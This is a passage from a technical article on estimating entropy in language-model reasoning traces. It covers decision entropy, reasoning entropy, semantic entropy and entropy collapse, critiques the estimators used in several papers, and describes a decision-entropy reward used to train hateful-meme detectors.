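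Σₑ p(e|x) H(d|e,x) ≈ (1/K) × Σₖ H(d|eₖ,x), with each eₖ drawn from p(e|x)

The probability belongs in the sum on the left, which runs over all possible traces once each.

### CDE by subtraction

Mei and colleagues also suggest estimating sequence entropy and reasoning entropy by sampling, then subtracting one from the other. Whether this works depends on whether both estimates use the same samples, which they don't specify.

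Suppose the two entropies are estimated from separate batches of 16 traces, each with the 5-bit standard error of the earlier example. The batches are independent, so their variances add, and the difference has a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 bits. A yes-or-no CDE must lie between 0 and 1 bit, but the subtraction might return 6 bits or −8 bits. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.1 bits would take 80,000 traces per batch.

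If both estimates use the same runs, the surprisal of each trace appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

−log₂ p(eₖ,dₖ|x) + log₂ p(eₖ|x) = −log₂ p(dₖ|eₖ,x)

The trace terms cancel exactly, leaving the mean surprisal of the sampled decisions given their own traces. This is an unbiased estimate of CDE, and its variance no longer depends on the length of the traces. It is still noisier than computing the entropy from the label probabilities, so there is no reason to subtract when those are available. If every trace leads to one label with probability 0.99, the standard error with 16 runs is 0.165 bits, about twice the true value of 0.081, while the label probabilities give 0.081 after a single trace.

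Rounding can disrupt even the exact cancellation. Many models run in bfloat16, a compact number format in which neighbouring values between 128 and 256 are 1 apart. If a program stores the two totals in that format, the decision's contribution can disappear. Computing the decision's surprisal directly is safer.

### CDE from repeated decisions

Some services return text without probabilities. For these, Mei and colleagues propose holding a trace fixed and resampling only the decision, which requires a service that can continue a partly written response. For each of K traces, a program collects R decisions, computes the share of each label, and puts these shares into the entropy formula as if they were the true probabilities. The program then averages these plug-in estimates over the traces. With K = 16 and R = 16, this requires 256 short continuations.

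Suppose the true probability of yes after a trace is 0.99, which gives an entropy of 0.081 bits. The probability that all 16 resamples are yes is 0.99¹⁶, or 85%, and the estimated entropy is then zero. If exactly one resample is no, the estimate is 0.337 bits. The average estimate over all possible batches is 0.052 bits, about a third below the true value.

The shortfall arises because the entropy curve bends downwards. The observed share of yes varies around the true probability, and the average of the entropies at those shares is lower than the entropy at their average. The plug-in estimate is therefore biased downwards unless the decision is certain. Only more resamples per trace reduce this bias, not more traces. If every trace has the same 0.99 probability of yes, 1,000 traces with 16 resamples each still average 0.052 bits.

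When every label is reasonably common, the bias is roughly (L − 1)/(2R) nats for L possible labels. The Miller–Madow correction, a standard remedy, adds this amount back, but counts only the labels that actually appeared. With two labels and R = 16 it adds 1/32 of a nat, or 0.045 bits, if both appeared, and nothing if only one did. The averages over all possible batches of 16 are:

| Probability of the likelier label | True entropy (bits) | Mean plug-in estimate | Mean after correction |
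|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.998 |
| 0.90 | 0.469 | 0.417 | 0.453 |
| 0.99 | 0.081 | 0.052 | 0.059 |

The correction works almost perfectly for an even split but does little for a near-certain decision, because most batches then contain only one label and the correction adds nothing. Always adding 0.045 bits would overcorrect at p = 0.99 and give a positive entropy to a decision that never varies. No formula based on a fixed number of resamples can remove the bias for every p, because its expected value is always a polynomial in p and the entropy function isn't one. So for a model whose decisions are mostly near-certain, frequencies can show that CDE is low but will not measure it accurately.

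### A reported bias for long outputs

Yang and colleagues blur the difference between frequencies and log-probabilities when they warn that, with few samples, averaging −log p over sampled tokens underestimates the entropy of long sequences because rare outputs are missing. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct reason through questions from the MMLU benchmark, estimated the entropy of its responses from 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 samples, and found that the estimate rose consistently with the number of samples. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral dissertation, repeats the experiment and the conclusion.

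Bias in the log-probability estimator cannot explain the rise. Both works also prove that the expected surprisal of each sampled token equals the entropy at its position, so the estimator's expected value is the same for 4 samples as for 64. For long outputs, Yang and colleagues recommend dividing the negative log-likelihood of each sampled sequence by its length. This is the same calculation as averaging −log p over the sampled tokens, which they warn against.

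An entropy estimate based on observed frequencies would rise with the number of samples. Sixteen long responses will almost certainly all differ, so each has an observed frequency of 1/16 and the plug-in entropy is log₂ 16, or 4 bits, whether the true value is 20 bits or 200. Increasing the number of samples from 4 to 64 would raise the estimate from 2 bits to 6.

Skewed surprisals could also make a single experiment's curve rise, even if the estimator is unbiased. In the 0.99 example, the mean surprisal of 16 sampled decisions is correct on average, but 85% of batches contain no rare decision and give 0.0145 bits, which is too low. The other 15% give estimates that are far too high. With 64 samples, only 53% of batches contain no rare decision, so a typical estimate is higher, although the average over all batches is the same. Neither appendix gives the formula behind the plotted curve,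 so the cause of its rise remains unclear.

### Disagreement and mutual information from the same traces

The K label distributions that give CDE also give an estimate of the marginal. The program averages the distributions, one label at a time, and computes the entropy of the result:

p̂(d|x) = (1/K) × Σₖ p(d|eₖ,x)

Subtracting the CDE estimate from this entropy gives an estimate of the reasoning-decision mutual information. Neither step needs further runs of the model. Averaging probabilities, unlike counting verdicts, also avoids the noise from randomly drawing a verdict after each trace.

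Both new estimates are biased downwards for the same reason as the plug-in estimate: the averaged distribution varies from batch to batch, and entropy is concave. In the toy model, each trace is equally likely to lead to yes with probability 0.99 or to no with probability 0.99. The marginal decision entropy is 1 bit, but the estimate from 16 traces averages 0.955 bits, because most batches contain more traces of one sort than the other. The CDE estimate is exactly 0.081 bits. The mutual information estimate therefore averages 0.875 bits, while the true value is 0.919.

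Anwar and colleagues' score for a single output, which they also use as a training reward, relies on the same kind of average. For trace i and its output dᵢ, in a group of K = 16, it is

Îᵢ = log p(dᵢ|eᵢ,x) − log [(1/K) × Σₖ p(dᵢ|eₖ,x)]

Anwar and colleagues describe this as a lower bound on the mutual information. An individual score can be above or below the true value, but the average score cannot exceed it because the group includes trace i itself. That trace produced dᵢ, so it tends to give dᵢ a higher probability than other traces do. This raises the group average in the second term and shrinks the difference.

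Taking expectations gives the size of the effect. The first term averages to minus CDE. The second, including its minus sign, averages to the expected entropy of the group's averaged distribution, which is at most H(d|x). The score therefore has the same expected value as the estimate from whole label distributions (0.875 bits in the toy model), but sampling the outputs adds variance.

The group size K also limits the estimate for long outputs. The group average is at least 1/K times the contribution of trace i alone, so no score can exceed log K, which is 4 bits for a group of 16. A yes-or-no decision shares at most 1 bit with its trace, so the limit is not a problem there. A program of several hundred tokens might share far more than 4 bits with its trace, but its score would still be at most 4 bits. Long outputs also take more computation, because each of the 16 outputs has to be scored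 after each of the 16 traces, for a total of 256 evaluations. With two labels, 16 label distributions are enough, one per trace.

Leaving trace i out of its own group average reverses the bias. The expected score is then at least the true mutual information, and for the toy model with 16 traces it is about 0.97 bits. The true value, 0.919 bits, lies between the expected scores of the two versions, and computing both requires no extra traces.

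### Details that change the result

Counting final answers over complete runs estimates H(d|x), not CDE, as the toy models showed. Several other choices also change what a program measures or introduce an error that more samples don't remove.

**Labels of several tokens.** Surprisals add up within a label, as they do within a trace, because Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues and others define an answer's probability as the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose a model chooses between two attack types with two-token names. It is equally likely to pick either first token, and the first token determines the second. The decision has 1 + 0 = 1 bit of entropy. Averaging over the tokens would give 0.5 bits, or 0.33 bits for three-token names, although the decision is equally uncertain. For a short list of labels, a program can score each complete label after the trace, rescale the scores to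 sum to 1, and compute one entropy over the labels.

**Spellings and synonyms.** "Yes" and "yes" are different tokens but the same decision. If each has probability 0.495 and "No" has 0.01, the entropy over tokens is 1.07 bits, which exceeds the 1-bit maximum for a two-way decision. Adding the probabilities of the two spellings first gives the correct 0.081 bits. Mei and colleagues describe this pooling as an option. They found no significant difference between a yes/no vocabulary and the full one, and used the full one so that the method would extend to finer labels. Their result probably depends on how consistently the model phrases its answers.

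When entropy is computed over the full vocabulary, tokens that are not labels can add to it. If 0.1% of the probability is spread evenly over 50,000 irrelevant tokens, they contribute about 0.026 bits, nearly a third of the entropy of a 99-to-1 decision. Keeping only the 10 to 50 most probable tokens removes most of this, and pooling over labels removes all of it.

**Truncated sampling.** Many decoders discard improbable tokens before they sample. One common method, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9. If yes has probability 0.92 and no has 0.08, top-p sampling at that threshold keeps only yes, and the entropy falls from 0.40 bits to zero. The same happens to every yes-or-no decision in which one answer has a probability of at least 0.9. As with temperature, all terms have to use the probabilities the decoder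 samples from, so the result describes the model together with its decoder. Yang and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both compute entropy this way.

Mei and colleagues suggest resampling decisions at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0. A decision with 99-to-1 odds at temperature 1 has 0.081 bits of entropy. At 0.7, the odds rise to about 709 to 1 and the entropy falls to 0.015 bits. Two studies using temperatures within this range could therefore report values that differ by a factor of five for the same model and trace.

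**Unfinished traces.** A trace that reaches the length limit has no decision. If such traces are dropped, the sample has too many short traces, which may come from easier lines of reasoning. Raising the limit is the best solution. If that is impractical, treating "no decision" as an additional label keeps the unfinished traces in the sample.

A per-token average breaks the chain rule, and its value also depends on how the division is done. Cheng and colleagues compared total entropy divided by mean length with an equally weighted average of each output's per-token rate. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, the first was equivalent to 3.57 equally likely choices per token and the second to 5.31.

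### One batch for all the terms

A program can estimate every term from one set of traces. It needs the input x, the number of traces K, one fixed set of decoder settings, and a list of labels with their accepted spellings.

1. Sample K traces and stop each where the decision begins. For each trace, add up the exact next-token entropies under the distribution the decoder actually samples from. If only the probabilities of the chosen tokens are available, add up their surprisals instead. Call the total rₖ.
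2. After each trace, compute the probability of every complete label, add up alternative spellings, and rescale so that the labels sum to 1. Call this distribution qₖ.
3. Compute the entropy of each qₖ. Call it hₖ.
4. Average the rₖ to get reasoning entropy, and average the hₖ to get CDE. Add the two averages to get sequence entropy.
5. Average the distributions qₖ and compute the entropy of the result, which gives marginal decision entropy. Subtract CDE to get mutual information.

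Step 4 adds entropies, whereas Mei and colleagues' alternative subtracts them, so noise in the reasoning entropy does not affect CDE. The rescaling in step 2 assumes that the model always chooses one of the listed labels. If it often writes something else, "other" should be a label too.

For a small example, suppose four traces about one meme have totals of 188, 214, 203 and 195 bits, and the probabilities of yes after them are 0.99, 0.99, 0.9 and 0.2. The averaged probability of yes is 0.77. The program returns:

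| Term | Estimate (bits) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning entropy | 200.0 | 5.6 |
| CDE | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Sequence entropy | 200.3 | about 5.6 |
| Marginal decision entropy | 0.78 | biased downwards |
| Mutual information | 0.44 | biased downwards |

For a dataset, the program repeats this for each input and averages every term over inputs. The standard error should come from the variation between inputs, as in Cheng and colleagues' analysis, which resampled whole prompts. With P prompts and M outputs per prompt, their error bound contains the factor √(1/P + 1/(PM)). Going from 16 outputs per prompt to infinitely many would reduce that factor by only 3%, while doubling the number of prompts would reduce it by 29%. So once each meme has a moderate number of traces, extra computing time is usually better used on more memes.

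## What reasoning entropy measures

Reasoning entropy, H(e|x), is an entropy over strings, so two traces that differ only by a comma count as separate outcomes, just like two traces that argue for opposite verdicts. Researchers often use the entropy of a model's output to measure how widely the model explores different lines of reasoning, but this entropy also reflects differences in wording.

### Meaning and wording

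Suppose we sort all possible traces into groups with the same meaning, and write m for the group a trace falls into. Anyone who knows the trace also knows m, so the chain rule gives

H(e|x) = H(m|x) + H(e|m,x)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the meaning, and the second is the entropy of the wording given the meaning.

If two models each write one of 16 equally probable traces about a meme, both have a reasoning entropy of 4 bits. The first model might interpret the meme as an attack in eight traces and as a pun in the other eight, so 1 bit comes from differences in interpretation and 3 bits from differences in wording. The second might give the same interpretation in 16 different wordings, so all 4 bits come from wording.

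Differences in wording can easily account for most of the reasoning entropy in a long trace. Each even choice between "so" and "thus" adds 1 bit, and 30 such choices add 30 bits. A choice between ten equally likely strategies adds only 3.3 bits, however different the strategies are. If the reasoning entropy is 200 bits, the choice of strategy contributes less than 2% of it.

The equation holds for any grouping, but the sizes of its two terms depend on the grouping. Grouping reasoning paths by every intermediate claim gives a larger meaning term than grouping them by overall strategy, because an arithmetic slip then counts as a change in meaning. The diversity of reasoning paths therefore has a definite value only after we decide which paths count as the same.

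### From short answers to whole traces

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, the entropy of the meanings of a model's answers. In one of its examples, a model asked to name the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over strings is 0.943 nats. Merging the first two answers reduces it to 0.325 nats, and the difference of 0.618 nats is the entropy of the wording.

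Kuhn and colleagues' method samples several answers and uses a smaller language model to check whether the answers in each pair imply each other, given the question. It groups answers that do into the same cluster and adds up the probabilities within each cluster. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 outputs by hand, the check was right for 92.7% on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces this check with distances between numerical representations of the answers.

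The 2023 paper's formula for estimating semantic entropy from samples needs a correction. Kuhn and colleagues average −log p over the clusters with equal weight and describe the result as unbiased. In the Paris example, when both clusters appear in the sample, this gives 1.20 nats instead of 0.33. The average has to run over the sampled answers, so that a common meaning counts more often than a rare one.

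Grouping answers by meaning helps find mistakes in short answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested 30 combinations of models and question sets. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, scored 0.790, and an entropy over strings scored 0.691. The clustering sometimes separated answers whose differences didn't matter. For example, when asked when a television service was launched, a model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, and the method counted this as uncertainty.

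Longer texts are harder to group because two paragraphs can agree on some points and not on others. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into individual factual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and measured the semantic entropy of new answers to those questions. This method discards the order of the claims, which matters little in a biography but is part of the argument in a reasoning trace.

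Several methods for reasoning models avoid the difficulty by grouping traces by final answer. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) does this to select training examples, and *SAGE* (2026) does it to filter training prompts. Both papers call the result semantic entropy, but entropy over final answers estimates the marginal decision entropy, H(d|x), so it would be zero for a model that finds ten different proofs of the same result.

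Other researchers try to group traces by how they solve the problem. *FlowBalance* (2026) has a language model sort summaries of 16 traces per problem into strategies, without showing it which traces were correct. *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (2026) extracts the main mathematical idea from each solution, has GPT-5-mini merge equivalent ideas, and counts the groups. Unlike entropy, this count doesn't depend on how evenly the traces are divided among the groups. Sixteen traces split 15 to 1 and 16 traces split 8 to 8 both have two groups, but their entropies are 0.34 bits and 1 bit. Because superficially different but unhelpful responses can inflate the count, the paper also computes a second measure from correct responses only.

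Such groups may be hard to find in the text. *Learning How to Cube* (2026) clustered 2,000 traces on logical satisfiability problems by their words and word pairs, with numbers masked. The best clustering had a silhouette score of 0.088, while well-separated clusters typically score above 0.5. Word counts capture meaning only crudely, so distinct strategies could still exist, but their labels would then depend heavily on the person or model assigning them.

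### The entropy of connectives

Uncertainty can also be split more finely, token by token. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that, among the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy in each trace, the most frequent were words such as "maybe", "perhaps", "wait" and "check". High entropy at "wait" could mean that the model is uncertain about the problem, or only that several connectives would fit.

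Papamichalis and Ruane separate these possibilities by fixing a list of connectives and formatting tokens in advance. They write s for the total probability of the tokens on the list. The entropy of the next token is then exactly

H(next token) = H(s) + s × H(which connective) + (1 − s) × H(which content)

where H(s) is the entropy of the yes-or-no choice between a connective and content. The equation is the chain rule again, applied to a single position.

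Suppose the next token is a connective, "wait" or "so", with probability 0.25 each, or a number, "12", with probability 0.5. The entropy is 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 bits, although the only number it could be is 12. At another position, the next token is "12" or "7" with probability 0.5 each. The entropy there is only 1 bit, but all of it is uncertainty about the number. A program that ranks positions by entropy would treat the first position as more important.

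Papamichalis and Ruane counted how often the two connective terms together exceeded the content term among the 20% of positions with the highest entropy. When models scored the text of existing solutions to grade-school problems, this happened at 0 to 3% of those positions for GPT-2 and Pythia, two older model families. The share was 19 to 24% for general, coding and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, and 26 to 41% for models trained on mathematical text or distilled from a reasoning model. Two general Qwen2.5 models also reached 33% and 35% when they wrote their own traces, so a high share isn't limited to specialized models. All the models had at most 3 billion parameters.

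Connectives account for a smaller share of the total entropy. When the distilled model wrote its own traces for the same problems, 20% of its average entropy came from whether to write a connective, 18% from which connective to write, and 62% from the content. Papamichalis and Ruane sampled the traces at a temperature of 0.6 but computed entropies from the unadjusted probabilities, so these percentages are approximate shares of H(e|x) for sampling at that temperature.

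The figures also depend strongly on the list of connectives. The standard list has 71 connectives plus formatting tokens, and leaves out mathematical operators. Adding 81 common function words, such as articles and prepositions, cuts the content share for the distilled model from 62% to 31%. The same addition raises the connective-driven share of high-entropy positions for one Pythia model from 0.4% to 28.9%.

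The choice of connective can affect a model's answer as well as its wording. A model that writes "wait" may go back and find an error, while one that writes "therefore" may continue to the wrong answer. Papamichalis and Ruane tested this by measuring the mutual information between a connective and the first content token after it. For the distilled model it was 0.81 nats, or more than 1 bit, so the choice of connective does affect what follows. Some of this effect may be grammatical, because "content" here means any token that isn't on the list, including "the". They also constructed a case in which a model chooses evenly between two connectives and that choice fully determines its final answer, so all of the 1 bit of answer entropy comes from the connective.

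### Steps with little entropy

If much of a trace is predictable, it might seem safe to delete the predictable parts. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, define the entropy of a reasoning step as the sum of its token entropies and prove a bound on what the step can contribute. For step Sⱼ and answer A,

I(Sⱼ; A | all other steps) ≤ H(Sⱼ | earlier steps)

The bound holds because the mutual information equals the entropy of the step given all the other steps, minus its entropy given those steps and the answer. The second entropy cannot be negative, so the mutual information is at most H(Sⱼ | all other steps). Knowing the later steps as well as the earlier ones cannot increase the average entropy, so this is at most the entropy given the earlier steps alone, which is the right-hand side. The proof is correct, and so is its extension to a set of deleted steps, where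 the bound is the sum of their entropies.

A model may still need a step that has low entropy. Suppose a model always writes "12 × 13 = 156" in its solution. The step has zero entropy and adds no information about the answer once the other steps are known. But if the model cannot do the multiplication in one go, it may need to read the result. Mutual information describes how steps and answers vary together across the model's own traces. It may not show what happens when a step is deleted, because the deletion gives the model an input that it might never have produced.

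The bound also applies to averages, so a low-entropy step can still decide the answer in a particular run. If a model writes the right number 99 times in 100 and a wrong one otherwise, the step has an entropy of only 0.081 bits, but it may decide the answer in the run where the number is wrong. Li and colleagues also propose dividing a step's entropy by its length, which breaks the bound. A ten-token step with one even choice and nine certain tokens has 1 bit of entropy, or 0.1 bits per token. If the choice determines the answer and no other step reveals it, the step carries 1 bit of information about the answer, ten times the normalized score.

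It therefore takes an experiment to show whether low-entropy steps are dispensable. In a test on 50 mathematics problems, Li and colleagues replaced steps with a placeholder and asked a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model to answer from what remained. When they removed the lowest-entropy steps first, accuracy held up until 80% of the steps were gone. It began to fall at 40% when they removed steps at random, and immediately when they removed the highest-entropy steps first.

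Removing 80% of the steps shortened the traces by less than 80%, because low-entropy steps tend to be short. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the traces became 30% shorter and accuracy stayed at 88.17%. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, accuracy fell from 63.33% to 56.67%, a difference of two problems out of 30. The accuracy of a larger model, QwQ-32B, fell from 79.13% to 74.07% on the same competition, but was only 62.07% without reasoning. On grade-school problems, QwQ-32B scored 93.56% with shortened traces and 93.86% without reasoning, so we can't use that benchmark to determine which steps matter.

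A broader test did not reproduce the advantage over random deletion. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (Candussio, Scalena and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on six models and several kinds of problem. No entropy rule significantly outperformed keeping random sentences. With at least half the trace deleted, one model preserved 78 to 90% of its original accuracy on AIME 2025 when the sentences kept were random, 40 to 79% when they were those with the lowest entropy, and 60 to 89% when they were those with the highest. Candussio, Scalena and colleagues deleted sentences outright, while Li and colleagues replaced whole paragraphs with placeholders, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

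Candussio and colleagues found an advantage for keeping low-entropy tokens only in mathematics. Digits have low entropy because there are few of them to choose from, but they carry much of the content of a calculation. When the researchers also restored the model's original internal activations at the kept tokens, keeping only numbers did better than keeping the low-entropy tokens. Keeping low-entropy tokens other than numbers did worse than random selection.

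### Longer traces have more entropy

Reasoning entropy sums the token entropies along a trace, so a model that starts checking every calculation twice could double its reasoning entropy without producing any new ideas.

Dividing by length creates the opposite problem. If a model with 60 bits of entropy over 200 tokens adds 200 tokens of fixed boilerplate, the total is still 60 bits but the rate falls from 0.3 to 0.15 bits per token. Kuhn and colleagues point out that length normalization amounts to assuming that uncertainty does not depend on length, which is only sometimes a reasonable approximation.

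Length can also affect a score that already averages over tokens. DeepConf, a method for choosing between traces, measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are at each token. It averages this confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and uses the lowest average as the trace's score. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) tested DeepConf on 16 traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for each of 500 problems, comparing right and wrong traces for the same problem.

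| AUROC for picking out correct traces | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf score | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Shorter trace preferred | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf score, effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Preferring the shorter trace did at least as well as using the confidence score. Once Mallappa removed the effect of length, the score did no better than chance. Part of the reason is statistical, since confidence drifts slowly along a trace and a longer trace has more chances to reach a low point. DeepConf's score is not an entropy, and Mallappa tested only one small model, but any entropy score that uses the highest or lowest value in a trace could have the same problem.

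### Falling entropy during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model samples solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful solutions more likely. Token entropy often falls during this training. Many researchers monitor this "entropy collapse" as a sign that the model has stopped exploring, and Mei and colleagues run a similar check in their hateful-meme study.

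Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, found that token entropy can fall while a model's planning phrases become more diverse. They separated these phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", from the calculations and other routine text around them. To find the phrases automatically, they clustered sequences of three to five words from successful solutions by meaning and kept the clusters that appeared in the most solutions. They then tracked the entropy of the phrases' frequencies in eight models. In the Qwen models, the token entropy of the routine text fell sharply early in training, while the entropy of the planning phrases rose steadily. In Llama, the phrase entropy began to rise only later. Accuracy and trace length rose along with phrase entropy.

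Wang and colleagues conclude that falling token entropy can mislead people into thinking that exploration has declined. That seems right, but their alternative, phrase entropy, doesn't measure the diversity of traces for one input either. A model that always writes the same trace, containing eight different planning phrases, has 3 bits of phrase entropy and zero reasoning entropy. The rise in phrase entropy does show that the models used a wider range of planning phrases, but not that repeated runs on one problem followed more varied strategies.

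The results on length suggest that when traces get longer, reasoning entropy, H(e|x), can rise even as average token entropy falls. For example, if training reduces the average from 0.5 to 0.3 bits per token but lengthens traces from 400 to 1,000 tokens, reasoning entropy rises from 200 to 300 bits.

Separating connectives from content shows another way that total token entropy can be misleading. In a simulation by Papamichalis and Ruane, token entropy fell by 0.49 nats because connectives became more predictable, while the content distribution did not change. In a second simulation, the connective terms rose by 0.42 nats, more than offsetting a 0.32-nat fall in the content term. The results were less dramatic in two real training runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, where entropy fell by an average of 0.13 nats and about 90% of the fall was in the content term. Yet in the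 run where entropy declined, the chance of getting at least one right answer in eight attempts rose.

Token entropy can also diverge from the diversity of final answers, a finding for which Papamichalis and Ruane cite *The Invisible Leash*, a 2025 paper by Fang Wu and others. The entropy split allows this divergence in either direction. Suppose a model starts with four equally likely traces, two leading to one answer and two to another, and after training has 16 equally likely traces that all lead to the same answer. Reasoning entropy rises from 2 bits to 4, while the marginal decision entropy falls from 1 bit to zero. Some training methods aim for agreement directly. According to *SAGE*, EMPO rewards a model when its sampled answers agree, without checking whether they are right.

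A fall in entropy may also be good or bad depending on which traces disappear. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that high entropy can reflect either productive exploration or confusion, and that low entropy can reflect either justified confidence or an early commitment to a mistake. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, respond by counting only the traces that reach a correct answer. Their effective entropy is

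H_eff = −Σ p(o|x) log p(o|x), summed over correct outputs o only

Effective entropy equals the probability of a correct output multiplied by the average surprisal of correct outputs. If correct outputs average 200 bits of surprisal, raising accuracy from 50% to 60% increases effective entropy from 100 bits to 120, even if the model uses no new strategies. Longer correct outputs also increase it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure mixes accuracy with diversity, and they evaluate strategies separately. Adding effective entropy to the training objective improved average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The model trained this way also produced a larger number of distinct strategies when they compared equal numbers of correct solutions to problems that it and the comparison model could both solve.

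A fall in reasoning entropy is more informative when it ends near zero. The meaning term can never exceed the total, so if a model's reasoning entropy drops to 0.5 bits, its diversity in meaning is at most 0.5 bits under any grouping, which would be good evidence of collapse. A drop from 200 bits to 150 is much less informative. Ten equally likely strategies account for only 3.3 bits, so after the drop all ten could remain, or only one. To find out, a researcher would have to sample traces for the same problems before and after training, with the same decoder settings, and group them by strategy using the same rules. Sixteen traces per problem may be enough to detect a large change if there are only a few strategies, although the plug-in estimate will be somewhat too low.

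## Decision entropy as a score and a training reward

CDE is much easier to measure than the diversity of reasoning. Mei and colleagues used it to score the reasoning of finished models and included it in the reward for training new ones.

### The task and the training

Most hateful-meme detectors output only a label, but moderators also want to know whom a meme attacks and how. Mei and colleagues therefore trained models to explain each meme before labeling it, although earlier attempts at this had made detection less accurate. They measured accuracy by binary F1. F1 combines the share of flagged memes that are hateful with the share of hateful memes that the model flags, and the binary version averages this score with the equivalent one for benign memes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model for images and text with 7 billion parameters, scored 75.0 on the main benchmark after ordinary fine-tuning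 on labels alone and 74.5 after standard reinforcement learning with an explanation before each label.

The main benchmark, HatefulMemes, contains 12,000 memes that Meta released in 2020. Some of the benign memes were made from hateful ones by changing only the image or only the text, so a model has to consider both. Later annotations cover seven types of attack and five protected categories. The second dataset, MAMI, covers misogynous memes, and the third, PrideMM, covers memes on LGBTQ+ themes. The three test sets have 1,000, 1,000 and 507 memes, respectively. Human-written explanations exist only for the hateful memes in HatefulMemes, and 246 of these explanations are in the test set.

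Mei and colleagues used CDE as a proxy for reasoning quality because they had so few explanations, and people disagreed too much about what makes a good one, to reward reasoning reliably and directly. Good reasoning may lead to sharp and correct decisions, but bad reasoning can too. One of their examples shows dogs with the caption "a group of men", and the dataset labels it hateful. Their final system also classified it as hateful, but partly because its reasoning treated the use of a dog as "speciesism", or prejudice against animals.

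The system, ExPO-HM, has three training components. First, the model learns from a policy manual to name attack types and targets. The manual is a list of definitions that Mei and colleagues adapted from the datasets' annotation guidelines. Second, the model is trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to the same meme and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The first half of this stage uses only the detailed categories, then the second half mixes in yes-or-no questions. Third, a CDE reward is added to the usual rewards for correct format and answers throughout the GRPO stage.

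### How the reward works

The reward depends on h, the per-trace decision entropy, and on whether the decision matches the human label. It has two thresholds, a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, a weight w = 0.2 and a penalty rate ρ = 0.25:

| Entropy after the trace | Decision right | Decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| h ≤ a | w | −ρw |
| a < h < b | w(b − h)/(b − a) | w(h − a)/(b − a) |
| h ≥ b | 0 | w |

A proof in the paper's appendix measures entropy in bits. On that scale, a yes-or-no decision falls below the lower threshold when one answer has a probability above 98.7%, and above the upper threshold when neither answer exceeds 89%. (In nats, the same thresholds would correspond to about 98% and 80%.) The format and accuracy rewards for a yes-or-no question are each 0 or 1. For a correctly formatted response, the rewards are:

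| Decision | Probability of the chosen answer | h (bits) | CDE reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0.99 | 0.081 | 0.20 | 2.20 |
| Fairly confident and right | 0.95 | 0.286 | 0.107 | 2.107 |
| Uncertain and right | 0.60 | 0.971 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Uncertain and wrong | 0.60 | 0.971 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Fairly confident and wrong | 0.95 | 0.286 | 0.093 | 1.093 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.99 | 0.081 | −0.05 | 0.95 |

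The reward gives an uncertain wrong answer the same 0.2 bonus as a confident right one, though Mei and colleagues describe it as tolerating uncertainty when the model is wrong. Even a wrong answer with a probability of 88% counts as uncertain and earns the full bonus. A right answer still earns far more, because the accuracy reward adds a whole point.

The paper's equations apply the weight w twice, apparently in error. Equation 11 includes w in the definition of the CDE reward, and equation 9 multiplies that reward by w again when adding up the total. Taken literally, the equations make the largest bonus 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and the penalty for a confident mistake 0.01. The text describes w as the maximum contribution, which is correct only if w is applied once, as in the table above.

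The slip would make no difference for some groups of responses. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model gives four right answers to one meme, three confident and one uncertain. Their totals are 2.2, 2.2, 2.2 and 2.0, and GRPO converts these to 0.58 for each confident answer and −1.73 for the uncertain one. A bonus of 0.04 instead of 0.2 gives the same converted scores. The size of w matters when a group contains both right and wrong answers.

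Without the CDE reward, all four responses in this example would have the same reward, and the model would learn nothing from the meme. The CDE reward makes GRPO reinforce the traces that led to confident right answers. If all four answers were wrong, GRPO would reinforce the traces that left the model least sure.

### Results on the three datasets

ExPO-HM had a higher F1 and a lower CDE than the GRPO baseline on every dataset, for both the 3-billion- and the 7-billion-parameter model:

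| Model and training | HatefulMemes F1 | CDE | MAMI F1 | CDE | PrideMM F1 | CDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, GRPO | 63.4 | 0.32 | 76.6 | 0.19 | 72.1 | 0.18 |
| 3B, ExPO-HM | 74.7 | 0.16 | 80.7 | 0.08 | 75.6 | 0.12 |
| 7B, GRPO | 74.5 | 0.26 | 76.8 | 0.09 | 73.2 | 0.14 |
| 7B, ExPO-HM | 81.1 | 0.03 | 82.3 | 0.04 | 78.7 | 0.08 |

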